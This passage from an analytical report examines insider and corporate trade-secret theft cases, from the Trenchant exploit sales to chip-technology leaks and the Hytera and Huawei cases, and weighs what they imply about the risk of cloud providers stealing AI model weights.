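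The prosecution's argument that Williams acted for money is the stronger one. Eight negotiated contracts, a false name and three years of deliveries are hard to explain by burnout, though it might explain one reckless email to a broker. Williams may well have been both ill and greedy, and researchers who study insiders' motives often find such mixtures.

The lawyer made a stronger case about what Williams had intended. The tools were unclassified commercial products, which he said Trenchant could sell to any customer without the government's permission, and Operation Zero had both commercial and government customers. He argued that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams "knew or intended" that the tools would go to the Russian state, and that they would have brought more serious charges if they had believed he did. Prosecutors did not charge Williams with economic espionage, a more serious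 offence under American law that covers stealing trade secrets while knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit.

They replied in effect that he had ignored an obvious risk, because the broker openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government. They also said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices around the world, including in the United States.

The defence also claimed Williams sold only the products he thought least likely to do harm. Outsiders cannot check this, because the descriptions of the tools are sealed. But he kept selling after finding that a second broker had his code, which suggests he was not very worried about where the tools went.

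### What carries over to a firm that hosts model weights

The lesson that applies most directly to AI models is about who oversees the investigation. Suppose an AI developer finds signs that someone has copied its model and alerts the cloud provider that hosts it. The provider would normally pass the matter to its head of infrastructure or security, who could be the thief or the thief's manager. To avoid repeating Trenchant's mistake, the provider would need investigators who report to someone outside that chain of command, and preferably outside the company.

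The AI developer would have one advantage that L3Harris lacked, because it is a separate company with its own security staff and, if it runs its own key service, its own records. But L3Harris owned Trenchant and could have sent in its own investigators at any time. The developer cannot question the provider's employees or search their offices, so it would have to negotiate for access or call the police.

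Trenchant's air gap may have worked perfectly against outsiders, but it could not stop a person who was allowed inside and had a portable drive. Much of the security at a data centre is also designed to keep strangers out, and would do just as little to stop a senior manager.

But Trenchant had less choice about whom it trusted than a cloud provider has. Its staff wrote, tested and updated the exploits, so some of them had to be able to read the code. A cloud provider can store a model for years and run it for millions of customers without any employee looking at the weights. Confidential computing is therefore at least an option, despite its weaknesses, for a developer worried about its host's executives. Trenchant could hardly have used it to keep the code from its own general manager.

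Williams also had unusual personal access for someone of his rank. He was technical, had apparently written some of the code he stole, and could take it without a subordinate's help. The founder of a small hosting firm may have similar access, but no vice-president at AWS does if the company's claims about its servers are true. The case is therefore better evidence about small hosts than about the three largest clouds.

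Model weights are harder to steal than exploits because they are much larger. An exploit is usually a small piece of software, and copying eight of them over three years would be hard to notice on a busy network. Copying several terabytes of weights would be much easier to notice unless the thief controlled the monitoring, and Williams could see everything that Trenchant logged.

On the other hand, someone who steals weights needs to succeed only once, because the copy will keep working without updates. Williams went back to the network repeatedly, partly because his contracts rewarded updates, and each visit was another chance for someone to notice. A weight thief might also be tempted to return if a buyer would pay for the next version of the model.

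The largest difference is probably the buyer. Operation Zero published its prices, tested the goods, offered written contracts and paid people whose real names it may not have known. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of the trade in hacking tools, calls brokers and resellers "essential enablers and connectors" of the trade's supply chain. Williams had worked in the industry for years and needed little more than an email account to enter that market.

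No comparable broker is publicly known to deal in stolen model weights. An executive would have to approach a rival developer or a foreign government directly, with no established price and some risk that the person who replied worked for the FBI. That should deter many people who would sell if it were easy, but it would not deter someone a foreign intelligence service had already recruited, because the buyer would have come to them.

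The lack of a market for stolen models may not last. US officials say Zelenyuk began trading in exploits only in 2021, the year before Williams made contact. A broker with money and a few customers who own data centres could presumably start trading in models as quickly.

Stolen model weights are harder to neutralise after a sale than stolen exploits. Once Trenchant knew which exploits it had lost, it could in principle have told the makers of the affected software, who would have repaired the flaws and made both the stolen copies and Trenchant's own useless. An AI developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen model, and can only wait for better models to make it less valuable.

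Trenchant's code reached other brokers, one of them offered it for sale, and the FBI heard about it. A company or government that wanted an AI model for its own research would have good reason to run the stolen copy privately and never offer it to anyone, so the model's developer might never get a warning like the one Trenchant received in October 2024.

Uren argues that governments should keep buying from firms like Trenchant because most agencies cannot build their own exploits. He expects governments to demand tougher personnel security from these firms. AI developers depend on cloud companies in a similar way, since few could build enough data centres of their own. But Williams, a former intelligence officer with no known misconduct before 2022, would probably have passed tougher vetting. Trenchant would have gained more from a rule barring anyone with super user access to its network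 from overseeing an inquiry into a theft from it.

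## Executives and suppliers who took chip technology

Williams stole from his own employer, but an executive at a cloud provider would be stealing from a customer. The chip industry has closer parallels, because chipmakers must share secrets with the firms that build their equipment and factories. South Korean prosecutors counted 117 leaks of industrial technology abroad over six years from 2017, including 36 of technology the state classes as nationally important, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

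Some people take what they know to a rival when they change jobs, and others obtain a company's files by working for one of its suppliers. In a few cases, someone who controls the sales and shipping records sends restricted goods to a country barred from receiving them. The people below did these things or are accused of them, and their ranks vary widely.

| Person | Position | Whose technology | Latest known stage |
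|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Former department head at Samsung | Samsung | Six years and four months after a retrial, April 2026 |
| Jeon | Former department head at Samsung | Samsung | Five years on appeal, October 2026 |
| Choi Jin-seog | Former Samsung executive and SK hynix vice-president | Samsung | Two trials under way in September 2025 |
| Lo Wei-jen | Former senior vice-president at TSMC, now at Intel | TSMC | Lawsuit and criminal inquiry, with some assets seized by July 2026 |
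| Shin | Vice-president of an equipment supplier | SK hynix and a Samsung subsidiary | Eighteen months, final in June 2025 |
| Chen Li-ming | Employee of the supplier Tokyo Electron | TSMC | Charged in August 2025 |
| Wally Liaw | Co-founder and senior vice-president of Super Micro | Servers with Nvidia chips, under US export controls | Charged in March 2026 |

### Knowledge carried to a rival

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Soon after its founding in 2016, it recruited a Samsung researcher who had prepared for the move by copying a process recipe into a notebook by hand. The recipe listed about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. The notes filled 12 pages, according to Edaily's account of the investigation and court testimony. Samsung might have missed the copying even if it had logged every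 file its staff opened.

Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at Samsung, was one of the people prosecuted over the affair. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026. In September he admitted wrongdoing for the first time and told the appeal court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's (채, 2026, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). The court reduced his sentence to five years in October (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*).

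Jeon's account deserves some weight. A defendant who wants a shorter sentence has reason to sound sorry, but Jeon had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much of the leaked technology CXMT had used, since that made the damage look worse. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), the technology let the company skip years of research.

In Kim's case, the recipe was only part of what CXMT needed. He allegedly took secrets from Samsung's partner firms and hired away about 20 engineers, according to DigiTimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. Even so, CXMT did not begin making DRAM for sale until 2019, three years after it got the notebook.

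The trial court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison. An appeal court cut this to six because he had not directly taken part in leaking some of the technology, and the Supreme Court then sent the case back for retrial. Prosecutors asked the retrial court for 20 years, while his lawyer said he had neither led the scheme nor been in a position to, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Seek 20-Year Prison Term for Former Samsung Manager*. The court sentenced him to six years and four months and fined him 200 million won (about $140,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*. A former executive of a partner company received three months in the same retrial, according to the Miami Herald.

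Choi Jin-seog is more senior, and prosecutors accuse him of building a company around the technology. In 2020 he founded Chengdu Gaozhen, a Chinese memory-chip maker, with 400 billion won (about $280 million) from a local Chinese government. Many Korean specialists moved there. Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China* reports prosecutors' claims that the firm used a DRAM process that cost Samsung more than 4 trillion won to develop, and that Choi received 86 billion won in shares and 1.8 billion won in pay.

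The main public evidence is speed. Chipmakers usually take four to five years to develop a 20-nanometre DRAM process, and Chengdu Gaozhen had one in 18 months. It became the second company in China to produce pilot wafers (trial batches), according to Asia Business Daily's *'4 Trillion Invested' Former Samsung Electronics Executives Smuggling Core Semiconductor Technology*. Copying would explain the speed, but hiring experienced people who already knew which approaches fail would also explain part of it. A court has to separate the two, and outsiders will find it hard to judge the result because the judges heard witnesses behind closed doors to protect Samsung's secrets.

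Choi can hardly have brought the process from Samsung himself, because he left in 2001, according to SamMobile, and Samsung began mass-producing 20-nanometre DRAM only in 2014. If the prosecutors are right, it came through younger people, such as his co-defendant Oh, a former senior researcher at Samsung who ran development in Chengdu. Choi contributed his reputation, his contacts and the ability to raise money, and an executive in that role may organise a theft without ever handling the secret.

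TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is suing Lo Wei-jen, a former executive who still had inside access when he retired in July 2025. Lo had helped bring its last three generations of chips into mass production (Zafar, 2026, *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel*). In autumn 2025 he joined Intel, a competitor he had worked for before TSMC. TSMC filed the suit in November, and Taiwanese prosecutors searched his homes.

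TSMC moved Lo to a strategy post with no responsibility for research in March 2024, but it alleges that he kept calling meetings with the research teams and asking about technology still in development. If this is accurate, it shows that changing an executive's job title does little to limit his access, because engineers who have answered his questions for years will not usually check whether he still needs to know. TSMC also says Lo told its general counsel at his exit interview that he was going to an academic institution.

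Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations had merit. The public case looks thin so far, since a plan to join a competitor and an interest in new technology fall well short of showing that Lo disclosed anything. By July 2026 the authorities had begun seizing his shares and property, and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute had removed him from its website, but neither step shows whether he took a secret.

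That same month, prosecutors indicted another former TSMC manager besides Lo over an alleged attempt to pass core technology to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026).

### Files obtained through a supplier

Shin's case is the closest parallel to theft by an executive at an AI developer's partner. Shin, whose conviction is final, was vice-president of a South Korean company that made equipment for cleaning chips during manufacture. While working with SK hynix, the country's second-largest memory maker, the company learned SK hynix's cleaning recipes and parts of its method for high-k metal gates, a way of building transistors that leak less current. Between 2018 and 2020, the company passed this information to Chinese competitors.

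Besides abusing a customer's trust, the firm took technology from a competitor, Samsung's subsidiary Semes, which had invented a machine that dries chips with liquid carbon dioxide. The firm secretly got blueprints for the machine from former Semes employees and used them to develop equipment for export to China.

Shin and his colleagues argued that their firm owned the technology. This is a natural defence for a supplier, because when engineers from two companies solve a problem together, it is often unclear who owns the solution. The courts rejected most of this argument. On appeal, the judges raised Shin's sentence from one year to 18 months and imprisoned three colleagues whose original sentences had been suspended. The Supreme Court upheld these sentences on 12 June 2025, along with a fine of 1 billion won (about $700,000) for the company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence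 Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*.

South Korea's intelligence service gave prosecutors the information that started the investigation. SK hynix could monitor its own network, but the recipes had left that network legitimately and the leak happened inside another company. An AI developer has the same difficulty with a cloud provider, except that it can encrypt its weights and keep control of the key. SK hynix could hardly do the same with a cleaning recipe, because its supplier needed to read it.

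In a separate case before the Suwon District Court, prosecutors accuse Choi, who ran the consultancy Jin Semiconductor, of obtaining blueprints and cleanroom data for a Samsung plant through Samsung's supplier network. The cleanroom data describes the conditions that give the most working chips. He allegedly wanted the material for a chip factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn would build in Xi'an, close to an existing Samsung plant. The other defendants include a former employee of a Samsung contractor, according to Reuters' *Trial starts for Korean chip exec accused of stealing Samsung secrets* (2023).

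Choi denies all the allegations. His lawyer told the court that he "never used or gave orders to use" Samsung's data, and that the material was neither secret nor nationally important. Choi has also said the factory was meant for early test production of DRAM, whereas Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes a different kind of memory, according to Silicon UK's *Trial Begins Of Samsung Executive Accused Of Stealing Chip Secrets*. That is a fair objection to a charge of building a replica, but it matters less to a charge of stealing, since cleanroom data would presumably help in any memory plant.

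The phrase about orders matters because five of his consultancy's former employees are also on trial, and the court may have to decide what he told them to do. A senior defendant can always say that a subordinate acted alone, and prosecutors of a cloud executive would probably face the same argument.

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for data on the 2-nanometre process, then TSMC's newest, so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win orders from TSMC. The colleagues allegedly photographed the material.

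TSMC discovered the leak through unusual activity on its own systems and reported it to the authorities. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chen and two TSMC engineers, and in December they charged the subsidiary with doing too little to prevent the leak. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no evidence that the data had gone to outsiders. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that on 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees, making their sentences final. The two were probably defendants in this case.

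Chen was not an executive, and prosecutors did not say that one sent him. But AI developers' suppliers have a similar temptation. A chip company that wants its next product to run a leading model well has good reason to ask how that model works, and some of its staff will have friends at the developer. Those staff would probably ask about the architecture rather than the weights, and might not think of it as theft.

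The two supplier cases also suggest that a developer has a better chance of catching someone who steals secrets from its own machines than someone who steals secrets it has already shared. TSMC's secret was still on its own machines when the thieves tried to take it, whereas SK hynix had already handed its secret over.

### Goods diverted by people who control the paperwork

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice-president and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. They also charged the general manager of the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker.

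Super Micro sold the servers and was paid for them, so the alleged offence was a breach of US export rules rather than theft in the ordinary sense. Those rules bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China without a licence. Prosecutors said a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and had many of them repackaged and sent on to China. Servers worth more than $500 million allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

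The defendants allegedly kept this up by misleading the checkers. Prosecutors said the defendants coached the buyer on its documents and filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors would count the right number of machines. Labels from the real servers were allegedly put on the dummies.

All of this comes from an indictment that prosecutors would still have to prove. They did not charge Super Micro, which put the two employees on leave and said the alleged conduct broke its policies. If the account is true, one of the company's founders deceived its own compliance staff, among others. He would not have needed to break into anything, because a sale of this size requires the support of senior people.

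An executive who hid a stolen model among a cloud provider's routine deliveries might have an easier task than one who secretly sent servers to China. Hiding the missing servers would require dummies in the warehouse, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks it will find nothing wrong.

### How weights differ from recipes and servers

Model weights are much harder to copy by hand than a chipmaking recipe. The researcher who went to CXMT needed 12 pages, but no one can memorise or write down a trillion numbers. Photographing a screen is also impractical, since copying one terabyte at 5,000 characters per picture would take about 200 million pictures. A senior person who leaves a cloud provider for a rival, as Lo left TSMC for Intel, can take ideas about how a model works or how to run it cheaply, but not the model itself.

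Anyone who does get a model's weights out, however, has much less left to do than someone who steals a chip process. Chengdu Gaozhen had hundreds of millions of dollars, a celebrated engineer, experienced staff and, allegedly, Samsung's process, and it still needed 18 months to reach trial production. A process recipe is written for particular machines, materials and habits, so experienced people have to adapt it to a new factory. A few engineers who know how to run large models could have a stolen one working within days, or rather longer if the developer had written it for an unusual chip.

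A cloud company that stole a customer's model weights would avoid most of the warning signs that come with stealing chip technology. A chip company attracts attention when it recruits 20 engineers from one competitor or its factory masters a process in a third of the normal time, and competitors can buy its finished chips and take them apart. The cloud company would already employ the right people, so it would have no need to recruit from the victim.

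The danger is therefore probably greater than the chip cases suggest at a partner that hosts weights, and smaller at one that does not. A buyer without its own data centre might combine the two kinds of crime by running a stolen model on diverted servers.

AI models lose their value faster than chip technology, which works in the developer's favour. Courts were still sentencing people in 2026 over a DRAM process that CXMT had obtained ten years earlier, and nobody suggested that the process had become worthless. Few AI models keep their value for even two years, so a thief has more need to sell quickly and less time to negotiate with cautious buyers. But Shin's case took more than four years to get from indictment to final judgment, so a court would probably convict someone of stealing a model only after almost everyone had stopped using it.

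## Theft ordered by a company's leadership

South Korean courts imprisoned Shin and also fined Shin's employer, because the theft served the company's business. When a firm's leaders want someone else's technology, they can run the theft like an ordinary project. Managers assign staff, the company pays the salaries and air fares, and several people can each do a small part that looks harmless on its own. Nobody has to find a buyer, because the firm will use the technology itself. The firm also writes the personnel files, entry records and internal reports that investigators would later want.

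When a company's leadership orders a theft, the company gets the gain, and its shareholders pay most of the penalty, although few of them knew about the theft. But a theft that involves many employees also has many witnesses, and their emails can become evidence.

### Sinovel, which took software it had agreed to buy

AMSC, an American company, made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. The Chinese turbine maker Sinovel was once its biggest customer, according to the law firm Orrick. By March 2011 Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

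The Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* describes how two Sinovel managers recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. The managers, the deputy director of research and development and a technology manager, persuaded him to join Sinovel and bring AMSC's source code with him. On 7 March he secretly downloaded it from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Sinovel then put software built from that code into several turbines in Massachusetts, whose American builders later helped to expose the theft.

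A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The court put AMSC's losses above $550 million, and AMSC had cut almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. The judge imposed the largest fine the law allowed, $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million and other victims $850,000. The total was just under $60 million, about a ninth of AMSC's losses and less than a tenth of the $800 million Sinovel had promised to spend with AMSC. The second comparison is a little unfair, because the $800 million would have bought equipment as well as software. Even so, the theft seems to have cost Sinovel less than buying the software would have.

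Nor did the managers pay much. When the court sentenced the company, both were living in China and Karabasevic was in Serbia.

### Hytera, whose chief executive did the recruiting

Hytera, which is based in China, and Motorola Solutions are the two main competitors in two-way radios. In 2006 Hytera was struggling to build a digital radio as good as Motorola's. In the appeal court's opinion, *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), Judge Hamilton called what followed "a large and blatant theft of trade secrets".

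Hytera's president and chief executive, Chen Qingzhou, started the recruitment himself in June 2007 by contacting G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia. Hytera offered Kok 600,000 shares, later worth about $2.5 million. Kok helped hire two more Motorola engineers. One of them stayed at Motorola for a time while secretly on Hytera's payroll, and downloaded more than a hundred documents to answer Hytera's questions about faults in Hytera radios. Together, the two later recruits took more than 10,000 technical documents, as well as source code.

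Hytera copied parts of Motorola's code directly into its products. Small errors in Motorola's code appeared in the same places in Hytera's, and some documents that circulated among Hytera's engineers still had Motorola's logo on them. By the time of the appeal, Hytera admitted the theft and disputed only the damages.

Hytera had been less frank during the litigation. According to Hamilton, it deleted stolen documents instead of handing them over, presented fabricated evidence that inflated its research spending, and obstructed inquiries into whether it could pay. Only a company can fabricate a history of its own research spending, though a lone thief can also destroy evidence.

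The appeal court upheld Motorola's awards of $135.8 million in compensation for trade secret theft and $271.6 million in punitive damages. It sent back a separate copyright award of $136.3 million to be cut substantially, partly because Motorola could not prove which server the engineers had copied from. Motorola kept duplicates of its code database around the world, and it could not claim Hytera's profits on foreign sales under copyright law without proving that a copy was made in the United States. AI developers also keep duplicates of their weights in many countries, so they should log which copy each person accesses.

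In August 2025 the trial court held Hytera in contempt over its newer radios, which *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes as "substantially the same product". The court ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. In March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million and put it on probation for five years, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026).

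Leaving out the copyright award, these orders add up to about $528 million. The trial judge had put Hytera's profits from the infringing radios at about $272 million between 2010 and mid-2019, and the research costs it avoided at $73.6 million. So if Hytera pays in full, the theft will have cost it far more than it earned. But Motorola sued almost ten years after Chen's approach, and the fine came nearly nineteen years after that approach. Prosecutors indicted seven employees in 2021. Kok pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and the other six are still wanted.

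### Huawei and T-Mobile's robot

The Huawei case is a closer parallel to a cloud company and its customer than the Hytera case, because Huawei was a supplier that T-Mobile had let into its laboratory, whereas Hytera was a competitor with no right to be inside Motorola. The account below comes from the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Huawei Device Co., Ltd* (2019), which prosecutors in Seattle have yet to prove. A judge has postponed the trial until 2027 (Weld, 2025, *Huawei Trial In Wash. Again Delayed, Till 2027*).

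T-Mobile had built a robot, nicknamed Tappy, that tapped the screens of new phones to find faults before the phones went on sale. Huawei's phones were failing the tests unusually often, and Huawei was developing a robot of its own in China. T-Mobile refused to sell or license Tappy, but in August 2012 it agreed to let approved engineers from Huawei's American subsidiary use the robot on Huawei phones, after the subsidiary signed two agreements not to photograph or copy it.

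Prosecutors say engineers at headquarters spent almost a year sending the American staff lists of questions about the robot, such as its camera resolution and arm speed. The staff were often reluctant. One wrote that T-Mobile was "VERY angry" about the questions, and another warned that asking for more "would only backfire". But they also sent photographs from inside the laboratory and suggested that headquarters send its own engineer to look at the robot.

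Huawei's headquarters sent an engineer to the United States in May 2013. Two colleagues used their badges to get him into T-Mobile's laboratory, where staff found him and told him to leave. He got in again the next day, took photographs and was told to leave again. About two weeks later, one of Huawei's American engineers carried a robot arm out in his laptop bag. The visiting engineer measured and photographed it overnight. His American colleague returned it the next day and called the incident a mistake.

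Huawei's American subsidiary then gave T-Mobile a report on its internal investigation, written by its employment lawyer and its head of human resources. The report blamed two employees, who it said had acted on their own, and Huawei dismissed them. T-Mobile asked for the pair's emails about the robot, but Huawei declined to provide them and said there were not many. In the same summer, prosecutors say, headquarters launched a scheme that paid monthly bonuses to staff who supplied competitors' confidential information. Two days later the American subsidiary told its employees that it did not condone the scheme.

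If the charges are accurate, the staff who carried out the thefts were following instructions, and the company blamed them when T-Mobile noticed. A developer that suspected its cloud provider would probably receive a similar report. T-Mobile could doubt Huawei's version because it owned the laboratory, the cameras and the badges, and its own employees had caught the visitor. A developer would find this harder, because the cloud provider would own the facility and its security systems and employ the people working there.

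T-Mobile won $4.8 million from a civil jury and dropped Huawei as a supplier, according to Hill (2017), in *T-Mobile US wins ‘Tappy’ testing robot lawsuit against Huawei*. In November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, as reported by Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*. The alleged victims included Cisco, Motorola and T-Mobile, so the verdict does not settle the allegations about T-Mobile's robot in particular.

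Huawei's lawyers argued that individual employees were responsible and that management corrected the problems once it learned of them, according to The Next Web's *Huawei’s US racketeering trial opens with prosecutors calling it a criminal enterprise* (2026). The jury seems to have accepted part of this argument, since it acquitted Huawei of racketeering, the charge in which prosecutors portrayed the whole business as a criminal enterprise. No individual stood trial. Huawei plans to appeal. The court will sentence it in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

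### An allegation between two American companies

Sinovel, Hytera and Huawei are all Chinese. Rippling's lawsuit against Deel may test whether the reach of American courts deters managers of American companies from ordering theft. Both companies sell software for managing staff and payroll. Rippling alleges that Deel paid a Rippling employee, Keith O'Brien, to spy on it. According to Fortune (2025), O'Brien said the same in a sworn statement to an Irish court and added that Deel's chief executive had suggested he stay at Rippling.

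Deel denies the claims. It has admitted a payment of $6,000 but says the money was for living expenses, according to CTech's *Rippling* page. It also says that Rippling pressured O'Brien into telling a false story. According to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling*, Deel claims that a Rippling employee used a fake company name to get into Deel's platform 58 times.

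Judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims go ahead in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel*, 2026). In September he refused to bar O'Brien's testimony (Stan, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*, 2026), but he has not decided who is telling the truth.

### Habryka's guesses about the cloud companies

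In November 2025 Oliver Habryka raised this concern about Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that hundreds of billions of dollars in market value depend on who has the best models, that a copy of a leading competitor's model would greatly help a company train its own, and that these three companies control the data centers where such copies run. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of them had a corporate espionage team capable of stealing a model, and about a 6% chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

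Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, and his main complaint was about what Anthropic had promised to defend against. But he also thought that the bet could become attractive within months, and he gave an example with numbers. Suppose that 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model. Suppose also that stealing a competitor's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is then 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the theft pays as long as

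0.03 > 0.10 × (share of value lost on exposure),

which means as long as exposure would cost the company less than 30% of its value. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is an expected gain of $90 billion against a possible loss of up to $900 billion.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table holds dependence on the best model at 30% and varies the other two inputs. Each entry is the largest loss if exposed at which the theft would still be profitable.

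| Theft raises the chance of having the best model by | 10% chance of being caught | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| 5 points | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 2 points | 6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Ten points looks too high, because a cloud company can already buy access to a competitor's released model and study its answers. The 10% chance of being caught may also be too low for a plan that needs data-centre staff, security staff and people who train models, any of whom could go to the police.

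Fines alone would do little to deter this kind of theft. US law now allows a court to fine a company up to three times what the stolen secret was worth to it. In Habryka's example, that is 9% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost is 0.9%, well short of the 3% gain. A fine that large is enough to deter a company by itself only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. Otherwise, the rest of the deterrent has to come from lawsuits, lost customers and the fear of prison.

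### Karnofsky's and Hodak's replies

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubted that any of these companies has a team whose job is to steal from its partners with executives' approval. He also thought executives were unlikely to agree to such theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

His first point is probably right but not very reassuring. Sinovel relied on two managers in its research department, and Hytera on its chief executive and three recruits. Neither seems to have had a standing team of spies. Both had an engineering problem that a competitor or supplier had already solved, and prosecutors say Huawei did too. The equivalent at a cloud company would be a model-building division that had fallen behind, led by someone who knew the head of the data centres. The company would not need to hire burglars, because its own engineers run the machines there.

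The second point is stronger, but its condition matters. Karnofsky wrote before Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use. A stolen copy is more valuable when the developer has judged the model too dangerous to release widely, so his reassurance weakens as developers withhold more models.

Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science, thought the idea of Microsoft sending spies into a data centre was absurd, and put the chance that it had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. He thought the theft would be a felony that sent executives to prison and probably led to the company's prosecution, and that the permanent damage to Microsoft would far outweigh any gain.

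Hardly anyone involved in the corporate cases has served time in the United States, which seems to contradict his point about prison, but that is mostly because the accused live abroad. An executive in Seattle could not avoid arrest so easily, and Peter Williams got more than seven years for selling his employer's secrets. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit felonies under enough pressure. This is true, but it supports only a small probability.

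The damage to the business is harder to judge. T-Mobile dropped Huawei, and Western governments shut it out of their networks on security grounds, yet Sisak and Neumeister describe Huawei's sales elsewhere as robust. Hytera was still selling radios years after a jury found against it. A cloud company has more to lose, because banks, governments and its own competitors trust it with their data. Amazon's cloud business has earned more than half of its operating profit in recent years. If a proven theft drove away half of its cloud customers, Amazon might lose a quarter of its value or more.

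Customers would not all leave, or leave quickly, because moving a large company's systems to another provider can take years and only a few providers are big enough. A loss of 10% to 40% of the company's value seems plausible. That range includes the break-even point under Habryka's numbers, but under most of the more cautious rows in the table, it makes the theft a clear mistake. Hodak is therefore probably right about the bet as it stood in 2025, but he overstates how obvious it is.

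### The Volkswagen comparison

Habryka expected that a theft like this would cause a scandal about as big as Volkswagen's, which he called a really big deal but not unprecedented. For years the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American regulators made this public in September 2015. Habryka argued that Volkswagen committed a plain fraud, with huge consequences, to gain much less than Microsoft could from a leading model.

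The comparison with Volkswagen is good evidence that a large and respected company can do something this reckless, but it also suggests that the theft would lose money. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, slightly more than the 30% drop at which Habryka's example breaks even, and the affair has since cost the company more than €30 billion. American courts also sent two of its employees to prison, one of them for seven years, which supports Hodak's argument.

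But Volkswagen went ahead anyway, which suggests that companies do not make these decisions by working out expected values. Its engineers could not meet American pollution limits within the available budget and time, so they found a way to make it look as if they had. The fraud then continued for years because stopping it would have meant admitting it. Hytera's theft began with a similar frustration. If corporate crime usually starts like this, a calculation showing that theft is a bad bet is only slightly reassuring, since the people under pressure may never do the calculation or may misjudge their chances of being caught.

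The comparison is weakest on detection. Volkswagen put its cheating software in 11 million cars, and university researchers noticed the problem by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Anyone could buy one of the cars and test it, but outsiders could not test a stolen model that a cloud company ran in private.

Habryka also suspected that a company might avoid the worst consequences by blaming someone junior. Volkswagen tried this when its American head told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible, and Huawei allegedly did the same in its report to T-Mobile. Both companies were eventually held responsible, but a jury convicted Huawei of conspiracy more than thirteen years after the company gave its explanation.

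### The year that the guess covered

Habryka's year ended in November 2026, and no attempt by any of the three companies appears to have become public. The closest public accusation against a leading AI company came in August 2026, when Apple said that at least 11 more of its former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". The accusation is of a different kind because it concerns people changing jobs, and OpenAI does not host Apple's secrets.

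The lack of reported attempts is only weak evidence against Habryka's 6%. He gave a 94% chance that nobody would try in a given year, so he and his critics both expected an uneventful year. An attempt might also have gone unnoticed. Motorola took almost ten years to sue Hytera, even though it could buy Hytera's radios and examine them. If the chance of an attempt was 6% and one attempt in ten would have come to light by now, the lack of news lowers the probability that somebody tried only to about 5.4%.

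A risk of 6% a year also comes to about 27% over five years, if the yearly figure stays the same. Habryka expected the temptation to grow as models become more valuable, while better protection of the weights, or prison sentences for a few executives, would lower the yearly risk.

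## Why individual executives steal and what deters them

An executive who steals for private gain can go to prison, unlike a company. Researchers know little about such executives because few appear in the case files. Most of the evidence comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has collected insider cases since 2002, and from psychologists who studied spies.

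### Entitled independents and ambitious leaders

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 thefts of confidential business information that American prosecutors took to court, and sorts the thieves into two types.

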